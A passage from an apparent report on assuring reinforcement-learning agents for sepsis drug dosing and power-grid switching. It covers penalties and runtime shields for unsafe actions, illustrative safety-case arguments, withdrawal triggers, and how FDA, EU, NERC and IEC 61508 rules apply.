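| D. Fluid overload | More than 240 mL of fluid an hour, with pressure of 75 or more, central venous pressure of 15 or more and over 10 litres already accumulated | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) | Less often |

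The researchers then subtracted 30 points from the reward whenever a decision in the records met one of the four definitions, and trained a new agent. They found by trial and error that a penalty of 30 was needed to change the policy.

| | Unsafe decisions | Change from clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 21,489 (2.2% of all points) | – |
| Original agent | 20,079 | 6% fewer |
| Retrained agent | 18,929 (1.9%) | 12% fewer |

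The retrained agent did slightly better than the original in three scenarios, with no significant difference in the fourth. It still made one of the four errors at roughly one in eight of the about 158,000 points where that error was possible. These counts come from the agent's training data, so they don't show how it would do with new patients.

The comparison with clinicians is less meaningful than it looks. Clinicians left low blood pressure untreated more often in patients who were otherwise fairly well, perhaps on purpose. Festor and colleagues tried to exclude patients for whom staff had stopped active treatment, but some probably remained. Some patients with a brain haemorrhage need unusually high blood pressure, so a decision that counts as unsafe in the table may have been right for them. The statistical test also treats every decision as independent, although many come from the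 same patient, so it overstates the certainty of the result.

Festor and colleagues estimated the value of the retrained policy at 90, compared with 99.5 for the original and 0 for clinicians, and concluded that the extra safety reduced performance only slightly. On the original AI Clinician's reward scale, from −100 to 100, a value of 99.5 would mean almost no deaths, while 0 would mean that about half of the clinicians' patients died. Neither outcome is believable, so the estimates can't show how much the change reduced performance.

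An agent trained with a penalty can also still make a forbidden decision if the expected later reward is larger than the penalty. A runtime shield with the same four definitions would block all 18,929 decisions, although doctors would need a way to override it for the exceptions. Both approaches depend on how well the definitions describe the danger. The retrained agent recommended low doses of vasopressor more often, possibly to correct low blood pressure. But any dose above zero takes a patient out of scenario A, even if it's too small to help.

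The study left out two parts of AMLAS, data management and testing in use. It also mentions hazards that it did not include, such as giving a large amount of fluid to a patient with heart failure.

### Limits on sudden dose changes

None of those scenarios covers a dose that is acceptable by itself but very different from the previous one. In 2020, Jia and colleagues tested a related sepsis agent for such changes. The agent had five vasopressor levels, with typical doses of 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786 micrograms per kilogram per minute. They counted the patients whose dose went directly between zero and the top level, in either direction, at least once.

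| Policy | Patients with such a jump, out of 2,160 | Estimated reward |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 57 (2.6%) | 7.16 |
| Learned policy | 756 (35%) | 10.9 |
| Retrained policy | 170 (7.9%) | 8.07 |

The original agent could not take the previous dose into account. To retrain it, the researchers added the change in dose as an input and penalised large changes. This removed more than three-quarters of the jumps, but the agent still made them in three times as many patients as clinicians did. About three-quarters of its estimated advantage over clinicians also disappeared. Either the penalty prevented some useful treatment or much of the advantage was never real, and past records aren't enough to tell which.

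The penalty applies only to changes above 0.75. A jump from the second-lowest level to the highest is 0.746, so it is neither penalized nor counted.

A shield could enforce a firm limit on how far the dose may move in one step, but the limit has to suit the length of the step. If the dose could rise by at most 0.2 every four hours, a patient who suddenly needed 0.786 would not get it until 12 hours after the first increase. For an adviser, a better rule might be to flag the change and ask the doctor to confirm it.

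### An illustrative argument for a sepsis adviser

This argument is an illustration, and no hospital has used it as a safety case. The claim is that senior doctors in one intensive care unit can see an adviser's suggested doses during a monitored trial without a material increase in serious harm.

The claim applies only to adults with sepsis who have continuous blood pressure monitoring and no known heart failure or brain haemorrhage. It also requires that the policy is frozen and has no connection to a pump, and that doctors choose their own dose before they see the suggestion.

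| Supporting claim | Evidence | Rests on | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The team has listed the serious hazards | The four scenarios, sudden dose changes and the STPA questions | Judgement | Lung injury and late treatment, among others, have no specific test |
| 2. The adviser never displays a dose that meets one of the four unsafe definitions | A shield, which the team tests by replaying past records | Data | A wrong blood pressure reading would mislead the shield |
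| 3. Doctors confirm any sudden change in vasopressor dose | The same replay, plus tests of the display | Data and simulation | Experts have to choose the threshold |
| 4. Doctors stop most of the other unsafe suggestions | The simulated ward round, in which they stopped 83% | Simulation | The errors in that experiment were extreme |
| 5. Staff notice missing or old measurements | Shadow running in the same unit, which the team still has to do | Data | Rare faults may not appear |
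| 6. Following the advice does not increase deaths | Estimates from past records | Data | Confounding could hide an increase |

Claims 2 and 4 don't fit together well, because the shield removes many of the obvious errors that the 83% is based on. The team would have to repeat the experiment with subtler errors and the shield running.

The evidence for claim 6 is too weak to support routine use, so the main claim covers only a trial, in which an independent board can look for extra deaths. If the main claim said "routine care" instead of "a monitored trial", the table would look much the same, but the evidence would not support the claim.

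### An illustrative argument for a grid agent

Another illustrative argument concerns an agent that suggests grid switching actions several hours ahead. The claim is that operators in one region can use the suggestions to relieve expected overloads without making the grid less secure. The policy is frozen, and operators approve every action and do not use the agent during storms or while restoring power after a blackout.

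| Supporting claim | Evidence | Rests on | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The team has listed the serious hazards | Overloads, loss of N-1 security, excess voltage, false measurements and layouts that operators can't reverse | Judgement | A new kind of failure could occur |
| 2. No suggestion breaks the N-1 rule | A shield simulates the loss of each component | Simulation | The grid model may be wrong |
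| 3. The model predicts line flows to within 5% | A comparison with flows recorded on the real grid | Data | The records contain few emergencies |
| 4. Voltage stays within its limits | A separate voltage study, since the Grid2Op competitions leave voltage control to the simulator | Simulation | Generators may respond differently from the model |
| 5. False measurements do not lead to harmful suggestions | Tests that corrupt the agent's inputs | Simulation | A real fault or attack may look different |
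| 6. Operators reject bad suggestions and can restore the old layout | Experience, until the team has run drills | Judgement | No study has measured operators' catch rate |

For claim 5, the team could use the approach in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025), which uses Grid2Op to disturb what a grid agent observes without altering the simulated grid. Xie also names communication delays as a hazard in *Safety Assurance of AI-Enabled Power Cyber-Physical Systems*, and the table has no claim about them. Planning hours ahead makes short delays less dangerous, but the argument should state that reason.

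Giving each row a probability and multiplying them could misstate the overall confidence, because the claims are not independent. If the grid model is wrong, claims 2 and 4 can fail together, and the tests for claim 5 may mislead as well. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* reports little evidence that any method of calculating confidence in a safety argument gives trustworthy results, and notes that supporters usually offer an example with a plausible answer rather than an experiment.

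### The Nimrod and the case against safety cases

In 2006 leaking fuel caught fire on a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case that declared it safe. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) describes what the official inquiry found. The manufacturers had written the safety case, and few of the people who flew or maintained the aircraft knew it existed. The safety case left 40% of the risks without a proper resolution, including the fatal one, which was that fuel could come close to very hot pipes in a compartment with no system to put out a fire.

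Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, criticises safety cases that set out to argue that a system is safe instead of examining why it might not be. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports existing beliefs. Nancy Leveson, the engineer who developed STPA, has made similar criticisms. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports that research shows this bias is extremely difficult or even impossible to avoid.

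Developers of learning agents choose the hazards, the thresholds, the reward and the tests, and can retrain the agent until it passes. The 30-point penalty and the 0.75 threshold were reasonable choices, but a team that wanted a better score could have adjusted either one.

Besides bias, a lack of precedent can lead analysts to overlook a hazard. A hazard list based on past European blackouts would probably have given too little weight to excess voltage, which had not caused one before the 2025 collapse in Spain and Portugal.

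Even with a complete list of hazards, better scores on old records wouldn't show that patients would be safer. Festor and colleagues compared the agent's suggestions with doctors' decisions only in situations that the doctors had helped to create, and an agent that influenced treatment would also encounter other situations.

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins defend safety cases against some of these criticisms, such as the idea that engineers write them only at the end of development. But they accept that confirmation bias is a credible concern, and Habli and colleagues point out that nobody has established whether most safety activities work or are worth their cost. Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases", but still calls them "invaluable" when people use them properly. That seems right for learning agents too, because without a written argument, the conflict between the shield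 and the 83% catch rate would be much easier to miss.

### Reviewers and counter-arguments

Independent reviewers can find errors that the authors no longer notice. In the AMLAS-RL paper, for example, the verification team also checked the vehicle with a mathematical model, but the printed formulas swap two outcomes. As written, they require the vehicle to crash in at least 60% of missions and reach its goal in at most 10%. The reported results show that the team checked the right outcomes, so the error is only in the printed formulas. In the safety case for a real plant, an engineer might copy such an error into the software.

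Independent assessment is scarce in this field. Hawkins co-wrote both AMLAS and AMLAS-RL, and Ibrahim Habli co-wrote AMLAS and both sepsis studies. They know the method best, but a hospital should also want an assessment from people who didn't develop it.

*Assurance 2.0* (2020) points out that outside reviewers usually arrive late, so it recommends that developers record objections, which it calls defeaters, from the beginning. It also describes a countercase, a full argument that the main claim is false. A countercase for the sepsis adviser might involve patients with undiagnosed heart failure. The adviser suggests an ordinary amount of fluid for them, the shield passes it because no limit applies, and a doctor who has seen hundreds of sensible suggestions accepts it. The team would then have to change the design or find evidence against one of those steps, for instance by planting such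 cases in a simulation.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) recommends a similarly systematic search, because developers may be trying to prove that their system is safe. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) propose a standard record for each objection, because teams now describe objections inconsistently and reviewers find them hard to check. But a standard record doesn't ensure that anyone thinks of the right objection. Haddon-Cave recommended giving the people who operate and maintain the equipment a major role in writing the case, which in a hospital would include the nurses who adjust the pumps.

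### Monitored assumptions and triggers for withdrawal

Some assumptions in a safety argument can become false after the system is deployed. Hawkins recommends deciding during design which assumptions to monitor, and restricting or stopping the system if new evidence contradicts the argument. These invented examples show how a team could record such a plan.

| Assumption | What staff monitor | Trigger | Response |
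|---|---|---|---|
| The adviser's patients resemble those in its tests | Suggestions that the shield blocks | 12 or more in 1,000 | Return to shadow mode |
| Doctors still check the advice | Planted errors in simulator sessions | The catch rate falls below an agreed minimum | Hide the advice until staff have retrained |
| The grid model is accurate | Predicted and measured line flows | An error above 5% on a key line | Stop suggestions until engineers correct the model |
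| The policy is the one that passed the tests | The software version | Any mismatch | Switch the agent off |

The first trigger assumes that the shield blocked about 5 suggestions per 1,000 in earlier tests. If that rate stayed the same and blocks were independent, 12 or more blocks would occur by chance in about one in every 180 batches of 1,000 suggestions. A 20-bed unit that received 120 suggestions a day would therefore have a false alarm about once in four years. In practice, false alarms would be more common, because one unusual patient can cause several blocks. If the true rate tripled, each batch would have about an 80% chance of setting off the trigger, so staff would probably know within a week or two. Mortality data would reveal a problem far too slowly, since detecting the half-point increase in the earlier example took about 26,500 patients.

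A trigger also needs a safe way to stop and a person with the authority to act on it. Doctors can go back to choosing doses without the adviser. Grid operators may first have to undo the agent's last few switching actions in an order that doesn't overload another line. The team should test that procedure before the agent makes its first suggestion.

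## What regulators and engineering standards require

A reinforcement learning agent falls under rules for medical software, AI in general or industrial control, depending on its use. None of the rules described here was written specifically for reinforcement learning. Medical regulators mostly examine a product before its maker can sell it, while infrastructure regulators mostly set duties for the company that runs the plant or grid.

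### When dosing software is a medical device

In the United States, software intended for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease is a medical device unless the law makes an exception. A 2016 law made one for some software that advises clinicians. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out how the Food and Drug Administration interprets it. The current version dates from 29 January 2026 and is not legally binding. Software escapes the device rules only if it meets all four of these conditions:

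1. It does not analyse medical images, signals or patterns, such as a stream of sensor readings.
2. It works from ordinary medical information, such as a diagnosis or a single laboratory result.
3. It gives a clinician recommendations to consider and does not direct treatment.
4. The clinician can check the basis for each recommendation and does not have to rely mainly on the software.

A sepsis adviser would probably fail the fourth condition. FDA does not accept that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can meet it, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to check the software's reasoning. FDA also says that urgency makes automation bias worse. An agent that reads a continuous blood pressure signal would fail the first condition too.

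Small differences can determine whether the device rules apply to software. FDA's examples of software that can fall outside them include a program that reads a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry and suggests several options for intravenous fluids. An agent that recommends a single volume for a patient in shock also advises on intravenous fluids, but the decision is urgent and the agent offers no alternatives. FDA does not intend to enforce the rules when only one option is clinically appropriate, but that policy hardly fits an agent choosing among 25 dose combinations.

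### Updating a policy after approval

A maker that significantly changes an approved device normally has to apply to FDA again. A predetermined change control plan lets the maker skip this step for changes it described in advance and FDA reviewed with the original application. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers all three main routes to market, including full premarket approval for the riskiest devices. It replaced the December 2024 final version in August 2025. The examples in this table are invented.

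| Part of the plan | What it contains | Example for a sepsis adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The changes the maker intends to make | Retrain every six months on new patients, with the same inputs and dose levels |
| Modification protocol | How the maker will develop, test and install them | Release a new policy only if it passes fixed tests, and keep the old one ready |
| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks, and how the protocol reduces the risks | Retraining could lower doses in rare states, so the tests include those states |

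This arrangement suits a frozen policy that the maker replaces from time to time. A maker can also propose updates that install automatically or differ between hospitals, but the plan must still specify the changes and how to check them. An agent that changed its policy after every patient would have to pass those checks each time.

The harder problem is finding a reliable test for updates. The maker of tumour-detection software can test each update on scans that specialists have marked. But nobody knows the right dose for a past patient, and the usual estimates of a dosing policy's performance from old records can rank random doses above doctors' decisions. An update plan that allowed the release of any policy with a better estimate would therefore look rigorous but rest on weak evidence. A more defensible plan for a dosing agent would cover modest changes, such as a better check for missing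 data, and require a new trial for a substantially different dosing policy.

Small losses from repeated updates can also add up. Suppose a plan allows any update that scores at most one percentage point below the version it replaces. Twelve monthly updates could all pass and together lower the score by 12 points. Comparing every update with the version FDA approved would prevent this. FDA asks makers to assess the collective impact of their changes as well as each change separately.

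*FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that the guidance also covers when a change still needs a new application. Connecting an advisory system to an infusion pump would almost certainly need one, because it changes what the device is for.

FDA has not finished its broader guidance on managing AI devices over their whole life. It published a draft in January 2025, and Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalising it is among the agency's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

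### Utah relaxes supervision in stages

Utah has instead tried letting a company earn more autonomy for its software as results come in. In October 2026 Nolla Health began a one-year pilot of an app that issues first prescriptions for topical acne treatments. The company does not present the app as reinforcement learning, so the pilot is useful here only as an example of staged release. The Utah Office of AI Policy has set similar stages for Legion, whose AI renews prescriptions.

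| | Nolla: first acne prescriptions | Legion: renewals |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors approve every prescription first | First 100 patients | First 250 requests |
| Doctors review every case afterwards | Up to 500 patients, at least weekly | Next 1,000 requests |
| Doctors review a sample | 10% each month, plus every escalation or side effect | Random sample each month |
| Required agreement with doctors | 95% | Over 98%, then over 99% |

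Nolla's first stage lasts at least four weeks and its second at least eight. Moving to the next stage also requires zero serious adverse events and written approval from the state, according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026). Sunil (2026) reports in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* that patients with severe or complex acne go to a human doctor.

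The stages limit how many people an early fault can reach, but they include too few patients to rule out rare harm. If none of 100 patients has a serious reaction, the true rate could still be about 3%, and if none of 500 does, it could still be 0.6%. The final stage is weaker at catching errors. If the app treated 1,000 patients a month and made five bad prescriptions, a 10% sample would have only about a 41% chance of including any of them. Reviewing every reported side effect helps if patients report them. For mild acne, this risk seems reasonable because most of the likely harms are recoverable.

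Agreement with doctors would be a poor test for a sepsis agent, which is supposed to improve on their decisions and so has to disagree with them sometimes. The test suits software that is supposed to do a routine job the way a doctor would. The OVISS rule and the doctors chose the same starting hour for vasopressin in only 14% of the patients for whom both recommended it. Under a 95% threshold, that rule would never get past the first stage, and a developer could pass by training an agent to imitate doctors. A dosing agent would need evidence on patient outcomes, preferably from a randomised trial, before it was given more autonomy.

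State approval doesn't remove federal duties. The FDA counts software as a device if it gives treatment recommendations to patients or analyses images for a medical purpose. An app that scans a patient's face to choose a treatment seems to do both, although the FDA chooses not to enforce its rules for some low-risk software.

Utah's first pilot of this kind, with the company Doctronic, began in January 2026 and has already caused a dispute. It automates renewals of drugs for chronic conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure. On 20 April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the fact. The board strongly recommended suspending the pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that each such agreement is "a controlled test"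 of whether a company can use AI safely enough to deserve temporary relief from the rules. That description is fair, but a test is more convincing if the people who license doctors help decide what counts as passing.

### The EU AI Act and safety components

The European Union's AI Act covers both treatment and infrastructure. Its requirements for "high-risk" systems include risk management, logging, human oversight, and proof of accuracy and robustness. High-risk uses include AI used as a safety component in managing critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. AI in regulated products, which in the 2024 text include medical devices, is also high-risk if the product needs an outside safety assessment.

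These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 and August 2027, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as *The National Law Review* reported that month. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including critical infrastructure, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The 2024 text covers listed systems already in use only if their design later changes significantly, so a grid agent installed before the deadline might avoid most of the duties for years.

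A grid agent may not be a safety component under the Act. The Act's definition includes any component whose failure endangers people or property, which a switching agent's failure could do. But the Act's introductory notes describe safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect it and "are not necessary in order for the system to function", such as water-pressure monitors and fire alarm controls in data centres. On that reading, a runtime shield could be high-risk while the agent it supervises is not. A utility could also argue that an agent used only to reduce operating costs has no safety role, even if a bad action could overload a line.

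For infrastructure, the supplier normally assesses its own system, with no outside body involved. The Act treats updates much as FDA does. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but changes to a system that keeps learning don't count as substantial if the supplier determined them in advance and documented them in the first assessment. A supplier could describe the permitted learning so broadly that almost any later policy would qualify, and there may be no outside assessor to object.

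### Control rooms, grids and nuclear plants

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* is guidance for the owners of critical infrastructure. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published it on 3 December 2025 with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment.

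In their guidance, CISA and its partners ask owners to understand how AI can fail, decide whether a particular use justifies the risk, test models continuously under clear governance, maintain human oversight, and ensure that systems can fail safely. They also mention process models that drift over time and AI that bypasses safety processes. Both risks apply directly to learning agents, and BCOOLER had already had trouble with drift. But the guidance is voluntary and sets no numerical threshold for safety, so an owner could follow it carefully and still not know whether 35 days of safe operation is enough.

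North American grid rules are mandatory but deal with AI only indirectly. NERC's CIP-010 standard requires utilities to keep a baseline record of the software on their more important control systems, including custom software, and to authorise and document any departure from it. They must also test changes to the most important systems before installing them, where technically feasible. Because the standard is meant for cybersecurity, a utility could meet it by showing that a new policy leaves its security controls intact, without having to show that the policy switches lines sensibly. If the utility treats the numbers inside a neural network as data rather than software, an agent might change its behaviour every night without the change being recorded.

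Another NERC standard, PRC-012, is more relevant. It covers remedial action schemes, which detect predetermined conditions on the grid and respond automatically, for instance by disconnecting generation. A regional coordinator must review a scheme before it enters service or changes function. If that rule applied to a learning agent, each functional change would need a review, and learning online would be almost impossible. However, an agent that responds to whatever state the grid is in may not fit the definition, because nobody has predetermined the conditions.

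The nuclear regulators of Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States jointly published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), which creates no new requirements. It recommends that developers judge each use by how much autonomy the AI has and how serious a failure would be, and that they rely on established safety engineering while AI standards are still being developed. It also stresses designing the wider system to stay safe if the AI fails, because engineers have no accepted way to calculate how often an AI component will fail. Under this approach, an agent that schedules inspections could need far less evidence than one that moves control rods.

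### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems, grades each safety function by how reliably it must work. A safety function might be "close the valve if the pressure exceeds the limit". The grades run from safety integrity level (SIL) 1 to SIL 4. The standard uses one scale for functions that have to act at most once a year and another for those that act more often or all the time.

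| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour, for frequent or continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-6}$ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-7}$ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-8}$ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-9}$ |

A learning agent could hardly qualify through testing. The 300,000 failure-free hours calculated earlier would show a rate below one failure in 100,000 hours, which only just reaches SIL 1 for continuous use. Reaching SIL 4 the same way would take about 34,000 years on one plant. The standard also requires disciplined development methods, because software faults come from design, not wear. Its 2010 edition advises against using AI to correct faults in software at SIL 2 and above.

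The usual solution is to give the safety function to something simpler. If a shutdown device protects the plant from the agent, its permitted chance of failing when needed is

$$p_{\text{fail}}\le\frac{f_{\text{tolerable}}}{f_{\text{demand}}}$$

where $f_{\text{tolerable}}$ is the accident rate that the plant can accept and $f_{\text{demand}}$ is how often the agent gives a dangerous command. Suppose the plant can accept one accident in 1,000 years and the agent gives a dangerous command once in 20 years. The device may then fail one time in 50, which is SIL 1.

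But engineers have to know that the agent is that good. Yokogawa's 35-day run could rule out only rates above about 31 dangerous commands a year. If commands came that often, the scale for frequent use would apply, and the shutdown device could have at most one dangerous failure in 1,000 years, or about $1.1\times10^{-7}$ an hour, which is SIL 2. Engineers therefore have to make up for weak evidence about the agent with a better shutdown device, and buying one is usually easier than running the agent for decades.

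ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), covers this arrangement, as well as AI inside a safety function and AI used to design one. It classifies AI technology by whether engineers can apply existing safety standards to it fully, partly or not at all. They could rarely apply those standards fully to a learned policy in a large neural network. Because the document is a technical report, it describes risks and methods, and a company cannot certify a product against it.

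Its planned successor, TS 22440, is meant to go further, with requirements in Part 1, guidance in Part 2 and examples in Part 3. The comment period on the draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* closed on 11 April 2026. Until the requirements are final, a company that wants to use a learned policy in a safety function has to negotiate with its assessor, case by case, what evidence is required.

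### Hospitals and utilities compared

| | Treatment | Infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Proof before use | FDA reviews most higher-risk device software before sale | Often the supplier or utility checks its own system; nuclear plants face much closer review |
| Reporting incidents | US makers report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions within 30 days, or five working days if they must act urgently | US utilities generally report major grid events within 24 hours or by the end of the next working day |
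| Control of updates | An approved change plan or a new application | The utility authorises, documents and sometimes tests its own changes |
| Liability | Maker, hospital and doctor may all be liable | Many US utilities are liable for outages only if they were grossly negligent |

Reporting in both fields depends on someone noticing an event. A blackout is obvious, and someone will probably report a pump that delivers ten times the right dose. But a policy that raises sepsis mortality by half a percentage point, as in the earlier example, produces no single event to report. To detect the increase, a regulator would have to require makers to compare outcomes across hospitals.

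Once its high-risk duties apply, the EU AI Act will require suppliers to report a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure within two days. Spain's grid was running again within a day of its blackout, so a supplier could argue that a similar blackout was reversible and that the two-day rule did not apply. If people died, the supplier would still have to report, but could take up to ten days. Extending the rule to all serious disruptions would help regulators learn more about near-disasters, such as the four minutes in which Texas almost lost its grid.

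Liability is the least settled of the four. In the United States, full premarket approval protects device makers from many injury claims under state law, but the more common and less demanding 510(k) route generally does not. Patients harmed by a later version of a policy may have trouble showing who was at fault, because the maker can point to the approved plan and the hospital can point to the doctor who accepted the dose. The Texas Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid, has sovereign immunity, which ended many claims over the 2021 outages.

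New EU product liability rules apply to products sold from 9 December 2026. They treat software as a product and allow courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it was defective. An injured patient won't have to prove that the maker was careless. The rules cover death, injury and damage to private property but not a business's lost income, so they wouldn't cover most of the cost of a blackout.

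### How strict the rules should be

Pendleton and colleagues, in a December 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment, want stronger safeguards soon for AI in critical infrastructure. They argue that adoption is outpacing the ability to manage the risks and that fixing problems later will be prohibitively expensive. They compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet. Utilities have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. They also point out that AI depends on power, water and telecommunications, which it increasingly helps to run. A failure in one of these services could therefore disable the software that operators were counting on for the recovery.

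The comparison with the internet is persuasive about timing, because an agent is easy to remove while staff still run the plant by hand every week and hard to remove once nobody remembers how. It is less persuasive as a case for strict rules on all AI in utilities, because much of that AI forecasts demand or schedules maintenance and never controls the equipment.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that a badly calibrated framework could keep useful tools from patients, discourage investment and let other countries take the lead. FDA Commissioner Marty Makary presented the January 2026 guidance on decision support as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation", but Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) finds no fundamental deregulatory shift in it.

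Delay can do serious harm. If a dosing policy cut the United Kingdom's pre-pandemic toll of 48,000 sepsis deaths a year by 1%, it would save about 480 lives annually, and each year of needless paperwork would lead to as many avoidable deaths. But old records can't reliably be used to distinguish that policy from one that would raise deaths by the same amount. Early vasopressin appeared to save lives in the OVISS records, but VASSPR did not confirm this, so waiting for that trial probably led to few additional deaths, if any. The argument against delay is much stronger for text-message coaching or cooling a building, where people can quickly correct a mistake and a long approval process might do more harm than it prevents.

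The two camps agree more than their tone suggests. FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI devices in August, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the paper's idea of ranking devices by how independently they act and how serious a wrong output would be. The nuclear regulators recommend nearly the same ranking. The camps disagree mainly about how much proof each rank should require and who should pay for it.

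Software that a hospital builds for itself is difficult to regulate, and it matters because university hospitals and their research partners develop many dosing agents. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to create a separate framework for AI that academic medical centres develop and use. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports his argument that the government should neither regulate these systems as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated. A lighter process could let a hospital test a sepsis adviser on its own patients sooner, but the hospital would be judging its own work unless the framework required an outside reviewer.
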